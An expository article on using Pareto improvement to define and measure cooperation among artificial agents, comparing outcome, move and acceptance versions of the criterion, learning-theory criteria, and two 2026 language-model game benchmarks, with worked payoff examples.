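# Pareto improvement as a criterion of cooperation in general-sum games

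## Games, utilities and Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. Game theorists use the idea, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, to compare outcomes when several decision-makers affect one another. Researchers who build and test artificial agents have adopted it as a criterion of cooperation. They count an agent as cooperative if it moves play towards Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off, or if it accepts changes that leave everyone at least as well off. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which evaluates 41 large language models in six games from behavioural economics, applies a simple form of the criterion by counting play close to a Pareto-optimal outcome as effective cooperation.

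### Games and equilibria

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) define a game as a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a utility for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions, which may involve chance. A utility is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so adding a constant to all of one player's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change that player's preferences. When the outcome depends on chance, a player's utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a fair coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 6 is worth 8.

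In chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, so some outcomes can be better for everyone than others. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) arrange games along a range from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflict, and they hold that cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict. Few games are pure conflict. If two players have two actions each, and games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Mixed motives are also the norm outside game theory. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, classes virtually all dealings between people as mixed-motive in its course unit *Mixed Motive Settings*.

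The best-known general-sum game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the credit for it usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, whom the RAND Corporation recruited after the Second World War to think about military strategy. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. In the version that appears in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, cooperating costs a player 1 unit and gives the other player 2. Adding 1 to every payoff changes nobody's preferences and produces this table, with Player 1's payoff first in each cell:

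| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns each player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector). Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2 instead of 1. To move from (1, 1) to (2, 2), both have to change at once, and the definition of equilibrium considers only changes by one player at a time.

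### Efficient outcomes and the Pareto frontier

Outcome *x* Pareto-dominates outcome *y* if *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y*) for every player *i*, where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s utility, and the inequality is strict for at least one player. Moving from *y* to *x* is a Pareto improvement. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation dominates mutual defection. An outcome is efficient if no available outcome dominates it. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) calls the relation defined here "strongly Pareto dominates" and uses "Pareto dominates" for a weaker relation that also holds when all players are indifferent.

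A richer example is a negotiation in which two players can settle on any one of five agreements, or on a lottery between agreements, such as a coin toss. If they reach no agreement, both get 0, and this pair of payoffs, (0, 0), is called the disagreement point. The prisoner's dilemma has no disagreement point of its own because the players don't bargain, but mutual defection is a natural substitute.

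| Agreement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | efficient |
| B | 6 | 5 | efficient |
| C | 0 | 6 | efficient |
| D | 4 | 4 | B dominates it |
| E | 8 | 1 | A dominates it |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | all five agreements dominate it |

B is better than D for both players, and A is better than E for both. Nothing dominates A, because no other agreement gives Player 1 as much as 10, and nothing dominates C, because no other agreement gives Player 2 as much as 6. B is also efficient, but showing this requires checking the lotteries as well. A lottery between A and C that matches B for Player 1 must pick A with probability 0.6, and it then gives Player 2 only 3.6, compared with 5 under B.

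An efficient agreement is not necessarily a Pareto improvement on an inefficient one. Moving from D to A raises Player 1's utility from 4 to 10 but lowers Player 2's from 4 to 2, so if Player 2 refuses the move, it is not refusing a Pareto improvement.

The negotiation can be drawn as a graph in which each outcome is a point, with Player 1's utility on the horizontal axis and Player 2's on the vertical axis. The no-deal outcome is at the bottom left, C is directly above it on the vertical axis, and A is far to the right and low down. A lottery between two agreements falls on the straight line between their points, so the lotteries fill in a five-sided shape with corners at no deal, C, B, A and E. D is in the interior. The Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient outcomes, which in this example is the upper-right edge of the shape. It slopes gently down from C to B, where Player 1 gains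 6 and Player 2 loses 1, then more steeply from B to A, where Player 1 gains 4 and Player 2 loses 3.

A Pareto improvement on a point exists if the shape extends straight up from it, straight to the right, or in any direction between the two. From E, for instance, the players could switch to a coin toss between A and B, worth (8, 3.5), which leaves Player 1 no worse off and gives Player 2 another 2.5. A coin toss between A and C is worth (5, 4) and lies below the frontier, although A and C are both on it.

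### Games without a "cooperate" button

In the prisoner's dilemma, an observer can tell whether an agent cooperated from the name of the action it chose. Most games have no action named "cooperate". In Bach or Stravinsky, a game that appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, two friends each choose a concert without consulting each other. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather go together than alone. The payoffs are (2, 1) if both choose Bach, (1, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Neither action is cooperative in itself, because whether it helps depends on what the other friend has chosen.

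Sourbut and colleagues describe two self-driving cars, each of which can take a motorway or a seafront road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6 and a car alone on the seafront gets 2. If both choose the same road, congestion cuts the payoff to 3 each on the motorway and 0 each on the seafront. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3. Here too no single choice amounts to cooperation, since both cars would get 0 if they both took the seafront. Both would do better if a coin toss, visible to both, decided which of them got the motorway to itself, because each would then have an expected payoff of 4. Without such a lottery, there is no Pareto improvement on the congested motorway, since (6, 2) and (2, 6) each leave one car with less than 3.

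In richer environments, there isn't even a list of actions that could be labelled cooperative. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in Gathering, a grid world where players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while after two hits. The agents can step, turn, fire or stand still, and none of these moves is "cooperate". The researchers reasoned that a defecting agent would try to get its rival out of the way, so they measured how often each learned policy (its rule for choosing moves) fired the beam while both players were active. Their framework needs two thresholds on such a measure to separate cooperative policies from defecting ones, and some policies may fall in between and count as neither. For a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves hunt the same prey, they counted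 how many wolves were present at each capture. Both measures are sensible, but each depends on a judgement about what cooperation looks like in one particular game, and neither carries over to other games.

Classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma are poor tests of cooperation in language models, however many rounds are played. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons: the games are too simple to generalise from, they probably occur in the training data, and the models' choices shift when the framing changes but the payoffs don't. The essay recommends studying properties of agents one at a time, including whether an agent proactively searches for potential Pareto improvements. Similarly, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) measures cooperative intelligence by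 how well an agent achieves mutual gains across many environments and partners, in settings where it can do well only by taking such gains when they arise.

### Rival definitions

There is no generally accepted formal definition of a cooperative agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course calls defining one "tricky" and an ongoing area of research, and asks students to draft their own definition. Sourbut and colleagues criticize existing definitions of cooperation as often informal or inconsistent. Formal definitions can also conflict, even for very simple games.

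*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) gives one definition based on payoffs. Two strategies count as "cooperate" and "defect" if mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and if a player never loses, and in at least one case gains, when its partner switches from defecting to cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, but the game with the two cars does not. Taking the motorway would have to be the cooperative choice, because the payoff is 3 when both cars take it and 0 when neither does, but a car on the motorway does better when the other car leaves it. Under this definition, the cars therefore have no choice between cooperating and defecting, although both could gain from the coin toss.

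*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (2024) defines successful cooperation as a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates. This is a useful target where stability matters, but mutual defection meets the definition in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because it is the only equilibrium. By contrast, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* treats play near the Nash equilibrium as strategic individualism, so it would class mutual defection as individualistic rather than cooperative.

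### What the Pareto criterion needs, and what it leaves open

The main attraction of the Pareto criterion is that it only requires comparing each player's own utilities across outcomes, never one player's utility with another's. If we multiply all of Player 2's utilities in the negotiation by ten, B still dominates D and A still dominates E. But the same change reverses the ranking of A and B by total utility. A's total is higher than B's before the multiplication, 12 against 11, and lower after it, 30 against 56.

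This is a considerable advantage for artificial agents. Sourbut and colleagues point out that the ordinary notion of welfare may not apply to machines, and that utilities that only represent each system's preferences may not share a common unit. They therefore treat cooperative success as mutual gains, perhaps relative to some non-cooperative baseline, and identify mutual gains with Pareto improvements.

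The criterion does not determine how the players divide those gains. A, B and C are all efficient, though Player 1 gets 10 at A and 0 at C. Moving from no deal to C is a Pareto improvement even though all 6 units of gain go to Player 2. No move between any two of A, B and C is a Pareto improvement, because each makes at least one player worse off. Choosing among them requires a further standard, such as a set of weights on the players' utilities or a bargaining solution (a rule that picks one outcome from the feasible set and the disagreement point).

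*AI and the Sense of Self* (2022) gives an example of an outcome on the Pareto frontier that leaves one player with a negative payoff, and warns that Pareto optimality alone can admit oppressive arrangements as fair. This is a decisive objection to treating efficiency as fairness, but a weaker one to using efficiency to measure whether the players realized the joint gains available to them, because how those gains were divided is a separate question.

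The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma. When one player defects against a cooperator, the outcome (3, 0) is efficient, because every alternative leaves the defector with less. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome of the four in the table, so an evaluator who knows only that the outcome was efficient cannot tell whether both players cooperated or one exploited the other.

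## Stating what the agent must do to count as cooperative

The Pareto criterion can apply to the outcome of an interaction, the changes an agent proposes, or the offers it accepts. An agent can meet one of these requirements while failing another. To state them, let *X* be the set of available outcomes and *s* be the current state, meaning what the players will get if nothing else changes.

- Outcome version: play ends at an efficient outcome *x*, so no *y* in *X* dominates *x*.
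- Move version: whenever the agent makes or proposes a change from *s* to *y*, *y* dominates *s*.
- Acceptance version: whenever another player offers a change from *s* to a *y* that dominates *s*, the agent accepts.

### Judging the outcome

*A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) defines efficiency relative to a set of outcomes, so whether an outcome counts as efficient can depend on the set chosen. The two self-driving cars get (3, 3) on the congested motorway. That outcome is efficient if each car can only pick a road, but not if they can take turns by the day, which averages 4 each.

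An agent that exploits a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma passes the outcome version, because (3, 0) is efficient. An agent whose partner always defects can reach only (0, 3), by cooperating, or (1, 1), by defecting. Of these, only (0, 3) is efficient, so, oddly, the agent has to let its partner exploit it to pass. An outcome depends on both players' strategies, so the outcome version works better as a test of a pair than of either member.

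### Judging moves and offers

The move version of the criterion applies only to what the agent itself does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who changes its action alone always makes itself or its partner worse off, so only a joint proposal can meet the criterion, such as a binding offer to move together from payoffs of (1, 1) to (2, 2).

An agent that never proposes anything also satisfies the move version as stated. A usable version must also require the agent to propose an improvement whenever one exists. Even then, Player 1 in the negotiation can open with E, worth (8, 1), because E is a Pareto improvement over no deal. E is inefficient, and the players reach the Pareto frontier only if someone then proposes A, worth (10, 2).

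If Player 2 follows the acceptance version and Player 1 offers E and then A, Player 2 accepts both, since its payoff rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2. If Player 1 offers D first, Player 2 accepts and gets 4. Moving to A would then lower its payoff by 2, so it can refuse A. Only B improves on D, and it gives Player 2 a payoff of 5. Player 2 therefore ends with 2 or 5 under the same rule, depending on the order of the offers, which a self-interested partner can choose to its own advantage. Whether refusing A breaks the rule also depends on the starting point. It does at E or at no deal, but not at D, so an evaluator needs a record of the state at every offer.

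The acceptance version also fails agents that refuse an offer because of how it divides the gains. Player 2 fails if it turns down E in the hope of getting B, even though B is efficient and turning down a poor first offer is ordinary bargaining. Player 1 fails if it refuses C, worth (0, 6), which gives it nothing beyond no deal. An evaluator can avoid failing Player 1 by counting only offers that make every player strictly better off, but Player 2 would still fail, because E is better than no deal for both players.

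### Learners that cooperate with their own copies

For agents that learn during play, researchers have mostly written criteria that depend on the partner. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements. Against a class of opponents that the designer specifies, the agent's payoff must approach that of the best response. Against all other opponents, it must at least approach the agent's security level, which is the payoff the agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. While meeting both requirements, the agent must earn a close to optimal payoff in self-play, against a copy of itself. It must also reach these payoffs quickly.

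The 2006 paper extends the criterion to any number of players. For two players it reduces to three conditions on average payoffs, where ε is a small tolerance:

- Targeted optimality: against a member of the target class, the agent averages at least *V* − ε, where *V* is the value of the best response to that opponent.
- Safety: against any opponent, the agent averages at least its security level minus ε.
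- Auto-compatibility: in self-play, the two copies' average payoffs are Pareto efficient.

Powers and colleagues consider the last condition stronger than its 2004 counterpart because it applies to the joint payoffs of both copies.

The security level in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, since a defector never gets less. An agent that lets its partner exploit it in every round averages 0 and fails safety, so the odd result of the outcome version no longer arises. But only auto-compatibility concerns joint gains, and targeted optimality can require exploitation. If the target class includes stationary opponents, which choose their actions with the same probabilities in every round, the agent must learn to defect against one that always cooperates, because that best response earns 3 a round. This follows from the purpose of the criterion, which Powers and colleagues call "agent-centric". It describes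 an agent that maximizes its own reward among other learners. Such an agent cooperates with its copies but may exploit any other agent.

The definition of a best response must account for the irreparable damage a learner can do before it knows which opponent it faces. Powers and colleagues describe two opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. One cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. The other cooperates until the agent first *cooperates*, then defects forever. No agent can do as well as possible against both, because its first move makes one of them defect forever. They therefore require the agent to achieve only the best payoff still available after an initial period of exploration.

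They also do not require the agent to have no regret, a common standard in the field. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by its partner. A partner playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Against this partner, an agent that minimizes regret defects throughout, because defecting is better against any fixed sequence of moves. The agent averages close to 1 a round, but would have earned 2 by cooperating. The regret calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, so it leaves out how the agent's defections affect what the partner does next.

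Their algorithm for stationary opponents shows how a learner can meet all three conditions. It plays one action for a set number of rounds and then another for the same number, a pattern that a stationary opponent is very unlikely to produce by chance. Copies of the algorithm use this pattern to recognize each other, then look for a repeating sequence of play that maximizes their total payoff while giving each at least its security level. If the partner turns out to be neither a copy nor stationary, the algorithm plays the strategy that guarantees its security level.

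For the two cars, this rule excludes leaving one of them on the seafront permanently, because that car would get 2 when it can guarantee itself 3 on the motorway. The rule allows any schedule that gives each car sole use of the motorway on between a quarter and three quarters of the days. These schedules all total 8 a day, so the rule still doesn't determine how the cars divide the gain.

Powers and colleagues themselves raise a harder objection, that an agent may not want to follow the criterion when its partner does. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one driver knows that the other will always protect its own security level, the first driver's best strategy is never to swerve. Two algorithms that satisfy safety therefore can't be best responses to each other in repeated Chicken. The criterion can still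 describe good conduct, even if it doesn't give every agent a reason to adopt it.

### A learner that sees only its own payoffs

The algorithm for stationary opponents must know the full payoff table and observe every player's actions. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) study what an agent can achieve when it knows only its own actions and payoffs. They keep two requirements. A *secure* algorithm has a long-run average payoff that is, with high probability, at least its security level minus ε against any partner. An *efficient* algorithm learns, with high probability, to play a nearly Pareto-efficient solution in self-play. They set no target class, so the agent need not exploit a naive partner.

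Their definitions are weaker than the terms suggest. They compute the security level from single actions only, although randomizing between actions can guarantee more in some games. They also count a solution as efficient unless some single combination of actions makes *every* player better off by more than ε. A sixth agreement worth (10, 1) in the negotiation would count as efficient, because A improves on it only for Player 2. The congested motorway also counts as efficient, because taking turns is not a single combination of actions.

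Crandall and Goodrich start from a simple rule called the S-algorithm. The agent keeps an aspiration level α, the payoff it considers acceptable. It repeats its last action if the payoff was at least α, and otherwise picks an action at random. After receiving a payoff *r*, it replaces α with λα + (1 − λ)*r*, where λ is between 0 and 1. The closer λ is to 1, the more slowly α changes.

Suppose two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma with slowly moving aspiration levels of about 1.5. After mutual defection, each has received 1 and picks its next action at random. If one exploits the other, the exploiter repeats its action while the victim keeps picking at random, until the victim defects too and both are dissatisfied again. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, which satisfies both, so they keep cooperating once both have done so. But if both aspiration levels sink to 1 before that happens,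 defection satisfies any agent that tries it, and the pair can settle on mutual defection. The rule therefore needs high initial aspirations and slow adjustment.

It is not secure, either. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's examples, the agent can guarantee itself 2 with a safe action that yields 3 or 2, while a risky action yields 4 or −9. An opponent that can see the agent's aspiration level lets the agent get 3 until that level rises above 2, then cuts the payoff to 2. The dissatisfied agent picks at random, and when it picks the risky action, the opponent makes it lose 9. They call this cycle "pumping". Adjusting aspirations more slowly reduces the losses but doesn't guarantee security in every game.

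Their remedy, SALT, occasionally shifts the agent's aspirations and learns which shifts lead to high payoffs. They report that SALT is provably secure in all matrix games and efficient in self-play in the vast majority of them. Other algorithms can learn the higher guarantee that comes from randomizing, but according to Crandall and Goodrich, this appears to prevent them from being efficient.

### Partners from the same population

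Self-play shows little about cooperation between agents from different developers. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, consider a population of different agents, any two of which may meet for a game of *T* rounds. Each agent knows its own payoffs but not its partner's. They call the population socially intelligent if each agent is *consistent*, meaning that it has little regret against any partner, and any two agents are *compatible*.

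Compatibility compares a pair with the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria of the one-round game. These are the equilibria for which no other equilibrium is strictly better for both players. Two agents are compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, there is such an equilibrium σ\* for which

(1/*T*) Σₜ [*G*ᵢ(σ\*) − *G*ᵢ(*a*ₜ)] ≤ ε for both players *i*.

Here *G*ᵢ(σ\*) is player *i*'s payoff in the equilibrium and *G*ᵢ(*a*ₜ) is its payoff in round *t*. The condition means that neither agent averages more than ε below its equilibrium payoff.

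Agents can satisfy both requirements with a coordination protocol. The population shares a convention that assigns one Pareto-optimal equilibrium to every combination of the two players' payoff tables, and each agent then follows four steps:

1. For the first *k* rounds, play a sequence of actions that encodes its own payoff table.
2. If the partner's moves don't match any valid code, switch permanently to a fallback rule that keeps regret low against anyone.
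3. Otherwise, play its part of the equilibrium that the convention assigns to the pair.
4. If its regret passes a threshold, which suggests that the partner is an impostor or has deviated, switch permanently to the fallback rule.

Loftin and colleagues prove that agents following this protocol are consistent and compatible with one another. An outsider that doesn't know the code triggers the fallback rule even if it is willing to cooperate. They therefore study how an agent can learn a population's conventions by observing its members, and they score the agent by its partner's regret instead of its own.

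When the comparison is restricted to equilibria, the criterion can detect a failure to coordinate on a better equilibrium, but not a failure to escape a bad equilibrium when no other equilibrium is better. Suppose two players get 2 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right and nothing if they differ. Both going right is an equilibrium, but a pair that settles on it fails the criterion because both going left is a better one. Mutual defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma still passes because the game has no other equilibrium.

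The restriction follows from the demand for consistency. Mutual defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which neither player has regret, so no population could be consistent and also match mutual cooperation. Powers and colleagues met the same conflict and gave up the no-regret requirement, while Loftin and colleagues kept it and lowered the benchmark. Giving up the requirement is better for a test of joint gains, because under the lower benchmark agents can pass despite mutual defection, the failure that makes the prisoner's dilemma a problem of cooperation.

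Efficient play can also fail the formula's test. If the two friends in Bach or Stravinsky alternate between concerts, each averages 1.5. The two Pareto-optimal equilibria have payoffs of (2, 1) and (1, 2), so one friend falls 0.5 short of each. If ε is below 0.5, the friends fail, although their arrangement is on the Pareto frontier. Loftin and colleagues also describe compatibility more loosely, requiring only that some Pareto-optimal equilibrium doesn't dominate the pair's payoffs. The friends meet that requirement. An evaluator who adopts this criterion has to choose between the two readings.

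The next table applies the criteria, with a small ε, to agents that play a repeated game against copies of themselves and settle into one pattern.

| Criterion | One always exploits the other, (3, 0) | Mutual defection, (1, 1) | Both cars on the motorway, (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome version, turn-taking allowed | passes | fails | fails |
| Powers and colleagues | fails on safety | fails | fails |
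| Crandall and Goodrich | fails on security | fails | passes |
| Loftin and colleagues (compatibility) | fails | passes | passes |

### Two benchmarks from 2026

Recent tests of language models use the criterion to score cooperation. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* names one Nash equilibrium and one Pareto optimum for each of its six games and places each model's play on a scale between them. The scale is called Pareto proximity, but despite the name, a lower score means more cooperation, since 0 is the Pareto optimum and 1 is the Nash equilibrium. By default, two groups of five copies of a model play together, with 50 simulations per model.

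The Pareto frontier can include outcomes other than the one a study names as the optimum. In the study's common-pool game, ten players each take between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 100, and each also receives three tenths of whatever remains. If nobody takes anything, everyone gets 30, and the study names this as the Pareto optimum. If one player takes 10 and the others take nothing, that player gets 37 and the others get 27 each. This outcome is also Pareto efficient, because any change that restored the others' losses would leave the taker with less than 37. It is the counterpart of (3, 0) in the prisoner's dilemma. The study avoids counting the lone taker as cooperative by measuring distance from zero extraction, but that means choosing an equal division in advance.

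The named optimum must also be correct. In Collective Risk, another of the games, ten players must together contribute 100 units over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. The paper gives the fair share as about 1.25 units per player per round, but an even split is 1. Any other split that totals exactly 100 would also be efficient.

In Weakest-Link, where everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, 64% of play was near the Pareto optimum, compared with 0.5% in the common-pool game and 2.4% in a public goods game. Full effort by everyone is an equilibrium in Weakest-Link, so a player gains nothing by holding back when the others make full effort. In the common-pool game, each unit a player takes earns it a net 0.7 whatever the others do, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to take the maximum. A team that did so would fail the outcome version, because it would be as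 far from the study's optimum as the scale allows, but it would still pass Loftin's benchmark, which compares only equilibria.

Larger models came somewhat closer to the optimum. Models ten times larger scored 0.051 lower according to the text, or 0.058 lower according to the regression table. Asking models to reason about the other players' minds lowered the score by 0.035, while asking for step-by-step reasoning had no effect. These effects are small compared with the differences between games, so an average over games depends heavily on which games the evaluator includes.

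*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores what agents do, the reasons they give and what they say to each other in 24 mixed-motive games. For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the behavioural score is the average of four indicators: how often the agent cooperates, how often both players cooperate, how much of the best payoff the agent earns, and how rarely it defects against a cooperator. The last indicator distinguishes exploitation from mutual cooperation, which efficiency alone can't do.

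The benchmark also defines a "Pareto efficiency gap", equal to (*W*\* − *W*) / (*W*\* − *W*ʳᵉᶠ), where *W* is the players' total payoff, *W*\* is the highest attainable total and *W*ʳᵉᶠ is a baseline total that the designers choose for each task. The gap measures a shortfall in total payoff, not distance to the Pareto frontier. In the negotiation, with no deal as the baseline, A has a gap of 0, B has one of 1/12 and C has one of 1/2, although all three are Pareto efficient. D has a gap of 1/3, so it scores better than C even though B dominates D.

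One episode illustrates why Xie and colleagues look beyond outcomes. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, cooperating for nine and defecting in the last. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while exploitation gives the defector 5 and the cooperator 0. If GPT-5.1 cooperated throughout, the average payoffs were 3.2 for Kimi and 2.7 for GPT-5.1. This pair of payoffs is efficient, so the episode would count as cooperative under the outcome version of the criterion. The benchmark's behavioural score, however, fell from 93 to 12 out of 100 in the last round. Its score for self-interest in the model's stated reasons rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in the middle six and 94 in the last. This rise is weaker evidence than the defection, because another language model assigns the scores for reasoning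 and stated reasons may not match the computation that produced the move.

### Choosing a version

The outcome version suits a developer who controls every agent in a system and wants to know whether the system wastes joint gains. It requires only the final payoffs and the set of available outcomes. Who exploited whom matters less if all the agents work for the same principal. The outcome version is a poor basis for judging a single agent that interacts with strangers.

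The move version is the better starting point for a single agent in a negotiation, provided the log records the state before each proposal and silence counts as a failure when an improvement exists. The acceptance version is easier to test, since an evaluator can present offers and record the replies. It suits cases where the offers come from a neutral source, such as a mediator or a fixed script. If a self-interested partner writes the offers, a high acceptance rate may be a weakness.

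A learning agent that will meet unknown partners needs a security condition as well as an efficiency condition. Powers and colleagues' criterion fits settings where the payoffs are known and the designer can describe the likely opponents. A designer who wants the agent to be considerate, however, should leave unconditional cooperators out of the target class. Crandall and Goodrich's criterion fits agents that observe only their own rewards. Compatibility is the only one of these criteria that covers separately built agents with private payoffs, and it suits games with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. In a game like the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an evaluator should also compare the pair's outcome with all the available outcomes.

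## Checking that the game offers joint gains to find

Every version of the criterion needs a game with some inefficient outcomes. If every outcome is efficient, no agent can miss a joint gain, so every agent gets a perfect score regardless of how it plays.

### Constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, the players' utilities add up to the same number *c* at every outcome. If *y* dominated *x*, at least one player would be better off at *y* and none would be worse off, so the total at *y* would be higher. But both totals equal *c*, so no outcome dominates another and every outcome is efficient.

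Lotteries don't change this, because expected utilities also add up to *c*. Every agent therefore passes the outcome version of the criterion, including one that plays at random. The move and acceptance versions never apply, since there is no improvement to propose or accept. The proof also works if a weighted sum of the utilities is constant, with all weights positive, so rescaling one player's utilities doesn't create joint gains.

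When a game is close to constant-sum, small errors in the utilities can change the score. Suppose two players divide 10 units, and the possible deals are (0, 10), (1, 9) and so on up to (10, 0). All eleven are efficient. An evaluator then overestimates Player 2's utility for the even split by 0.1 and records it as (5, 5.1). If lotteries are available, (8, 2) now looks inefficient, because a 40% chance of the even split and a 60% chance of (10, 0) is worth (8, 2.04). This one error makes eight of the eleven deals look inefficient, all except the even split and the two extremes.

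The apparent gains in this example are at most about 0.08. An evaluator can avoid the problem by ignoring improvements smaller than the likely error in the utilities. If no improvements remain, the game is unsuitable for the test.

### More players, more efficient deals

Adding players has a similar effect even when nobody's interests are directly opposed. Suppose there are 100 possible deals, and each player's utilities for them are independent draws from a continuous distribution, so ties don't occur.

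With two players, we can sort the deals from best to worst for Player 1. The deal in place *k* is efficient exactly when Player 2 prefers it to all the deals above it, because every deal below it is worse for Player 1. Player 2's favourite among the first *k* deals is equally likely to be any of them, so deal *k* is efficient with probability 1/*k*. The expected number of efficient deals is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, the hundredth harmonic number, or about 5.2. This argument uses only the players' rankings. *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games* likewise represents each outcome of a two-player game as a pair of ranks and the efficient outcomes as the undominated pairs.

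The chance that all ten players prefer one given deal to another is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. For each deal there are 99 others, so the chance that at least one of them dominates it is at most 99/1024, or 9.7%. On average, then, at least 90% of the deals are Pareto efficient.

Sorting also gives exact averages. If *E*(*n*, *d*) is the expected number of efficient deals among *n* deals with *d* players, then *E*(*n*, *d*) is the sum of *E*(*k*, *d* − 1)/*k* for *k* from 1 to *n*, starting from *E*(*k*, 1) = 1. The deal in place *k* must be efficient among the first *k* deals for the remaining *d* − 1 players. The formula gives these average shares of efficient deals:

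| Players | 100 deals | 1,024 deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 16% |
| 7 | 73% | 40% |
| 10 | 94% | 76% |

A larger set of possible deals makes joint gains more likely, but only slowly. Engineers meet the same problem when they optimize a design for many objectives, which play the role of players. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues calculate in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) that if *m* objectives are independent, one of two random solutions dominates the other with probability 1/2^(*m*−1). They also tested problems with 1,024 solutions, each a string of ten bits that contribute separately to every objective. A negotiation over ten yes-or-no issues has the same structure. Fewer than 5% of solutions were efficient with two objectives, about 50% with seven and more than 99% with twenty.

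### Correlated preferences

Real parties often share some interests, which the convenient assumption of independent preferences ignores. If the ten players form two blocs and everyone within a bloc ranks the deals identically, the game effectively has two players, and only about 5 of the 100 deals are efficient. If all ten players agree, only one deal is efficient. Opposed preferences raise the share of efficient deals.

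In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) generated problems with 262,144 solutions and two, three or five objectives. Varying the correlation between the objectives changed the number of efficient solutions by several orders of magnitude.

They also point out that if every pair among *M* objectives has the same correlation ρ, then ρ cannot be lower than −1/(*M* − 1). If each player's utilities are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the variance of the sum across players is *M* + *M*(*M* − 1)ρ, which cannot be negative. At the lower limit it is zero, so the sum is the same at every outcome and the game is constant-sum. This requires a correlation of −1 with two players, but only −1/9 between every pair with ten. An evaluator who finds only weak conflict between pairs of players therefore can't conclude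 that the group has much to gain jointly.

A game has a single efficient outcome only if every player ranks the same outcome first. According to *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes*, the share of such games falls from one in four with two players to fewer than one in a billion with six.

### When self-interested play is already efficient

A game can have many inefficient outcomes that self-interested agents avoid anyway. In *Cooperation and self-interest*, Cohen (1998) studied how often this happens in random games, where every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. He asked how likely a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomizes, is to be efficient among the pure outcomes.

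In a game with two players, two actions each and payoffs drawn independently at random, each player's equilibrium payoff is the larger of two draws, since the player would otherwise switch actions. An outcome where only one player switches can't Pareto-dominate the equilibrium, because that player is worse off there. The outcome where both switch dominates only if each player's payoff there, a third draw, exceeds the larger of the first two. The chance of this is 1/3 for each player and 1/9 for both, so the equilibrium is efficient with probability 8/9 and inefficient, as in the prisoner's dilemma, with probability 1/9.

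For a fixed number of players, Cohen found that the risk of an inefficient equilibrium apparently rises with the number of actions but stays below a limit less than 1. Taylor (2010) presents Cohen's results in a set of slides, *How Often Should One Cooperate?*, and reports that the chance of an efficient equilibrium stays above 1/*e*, or about 37%. For two players, his formula for this chance approaches about 60%.

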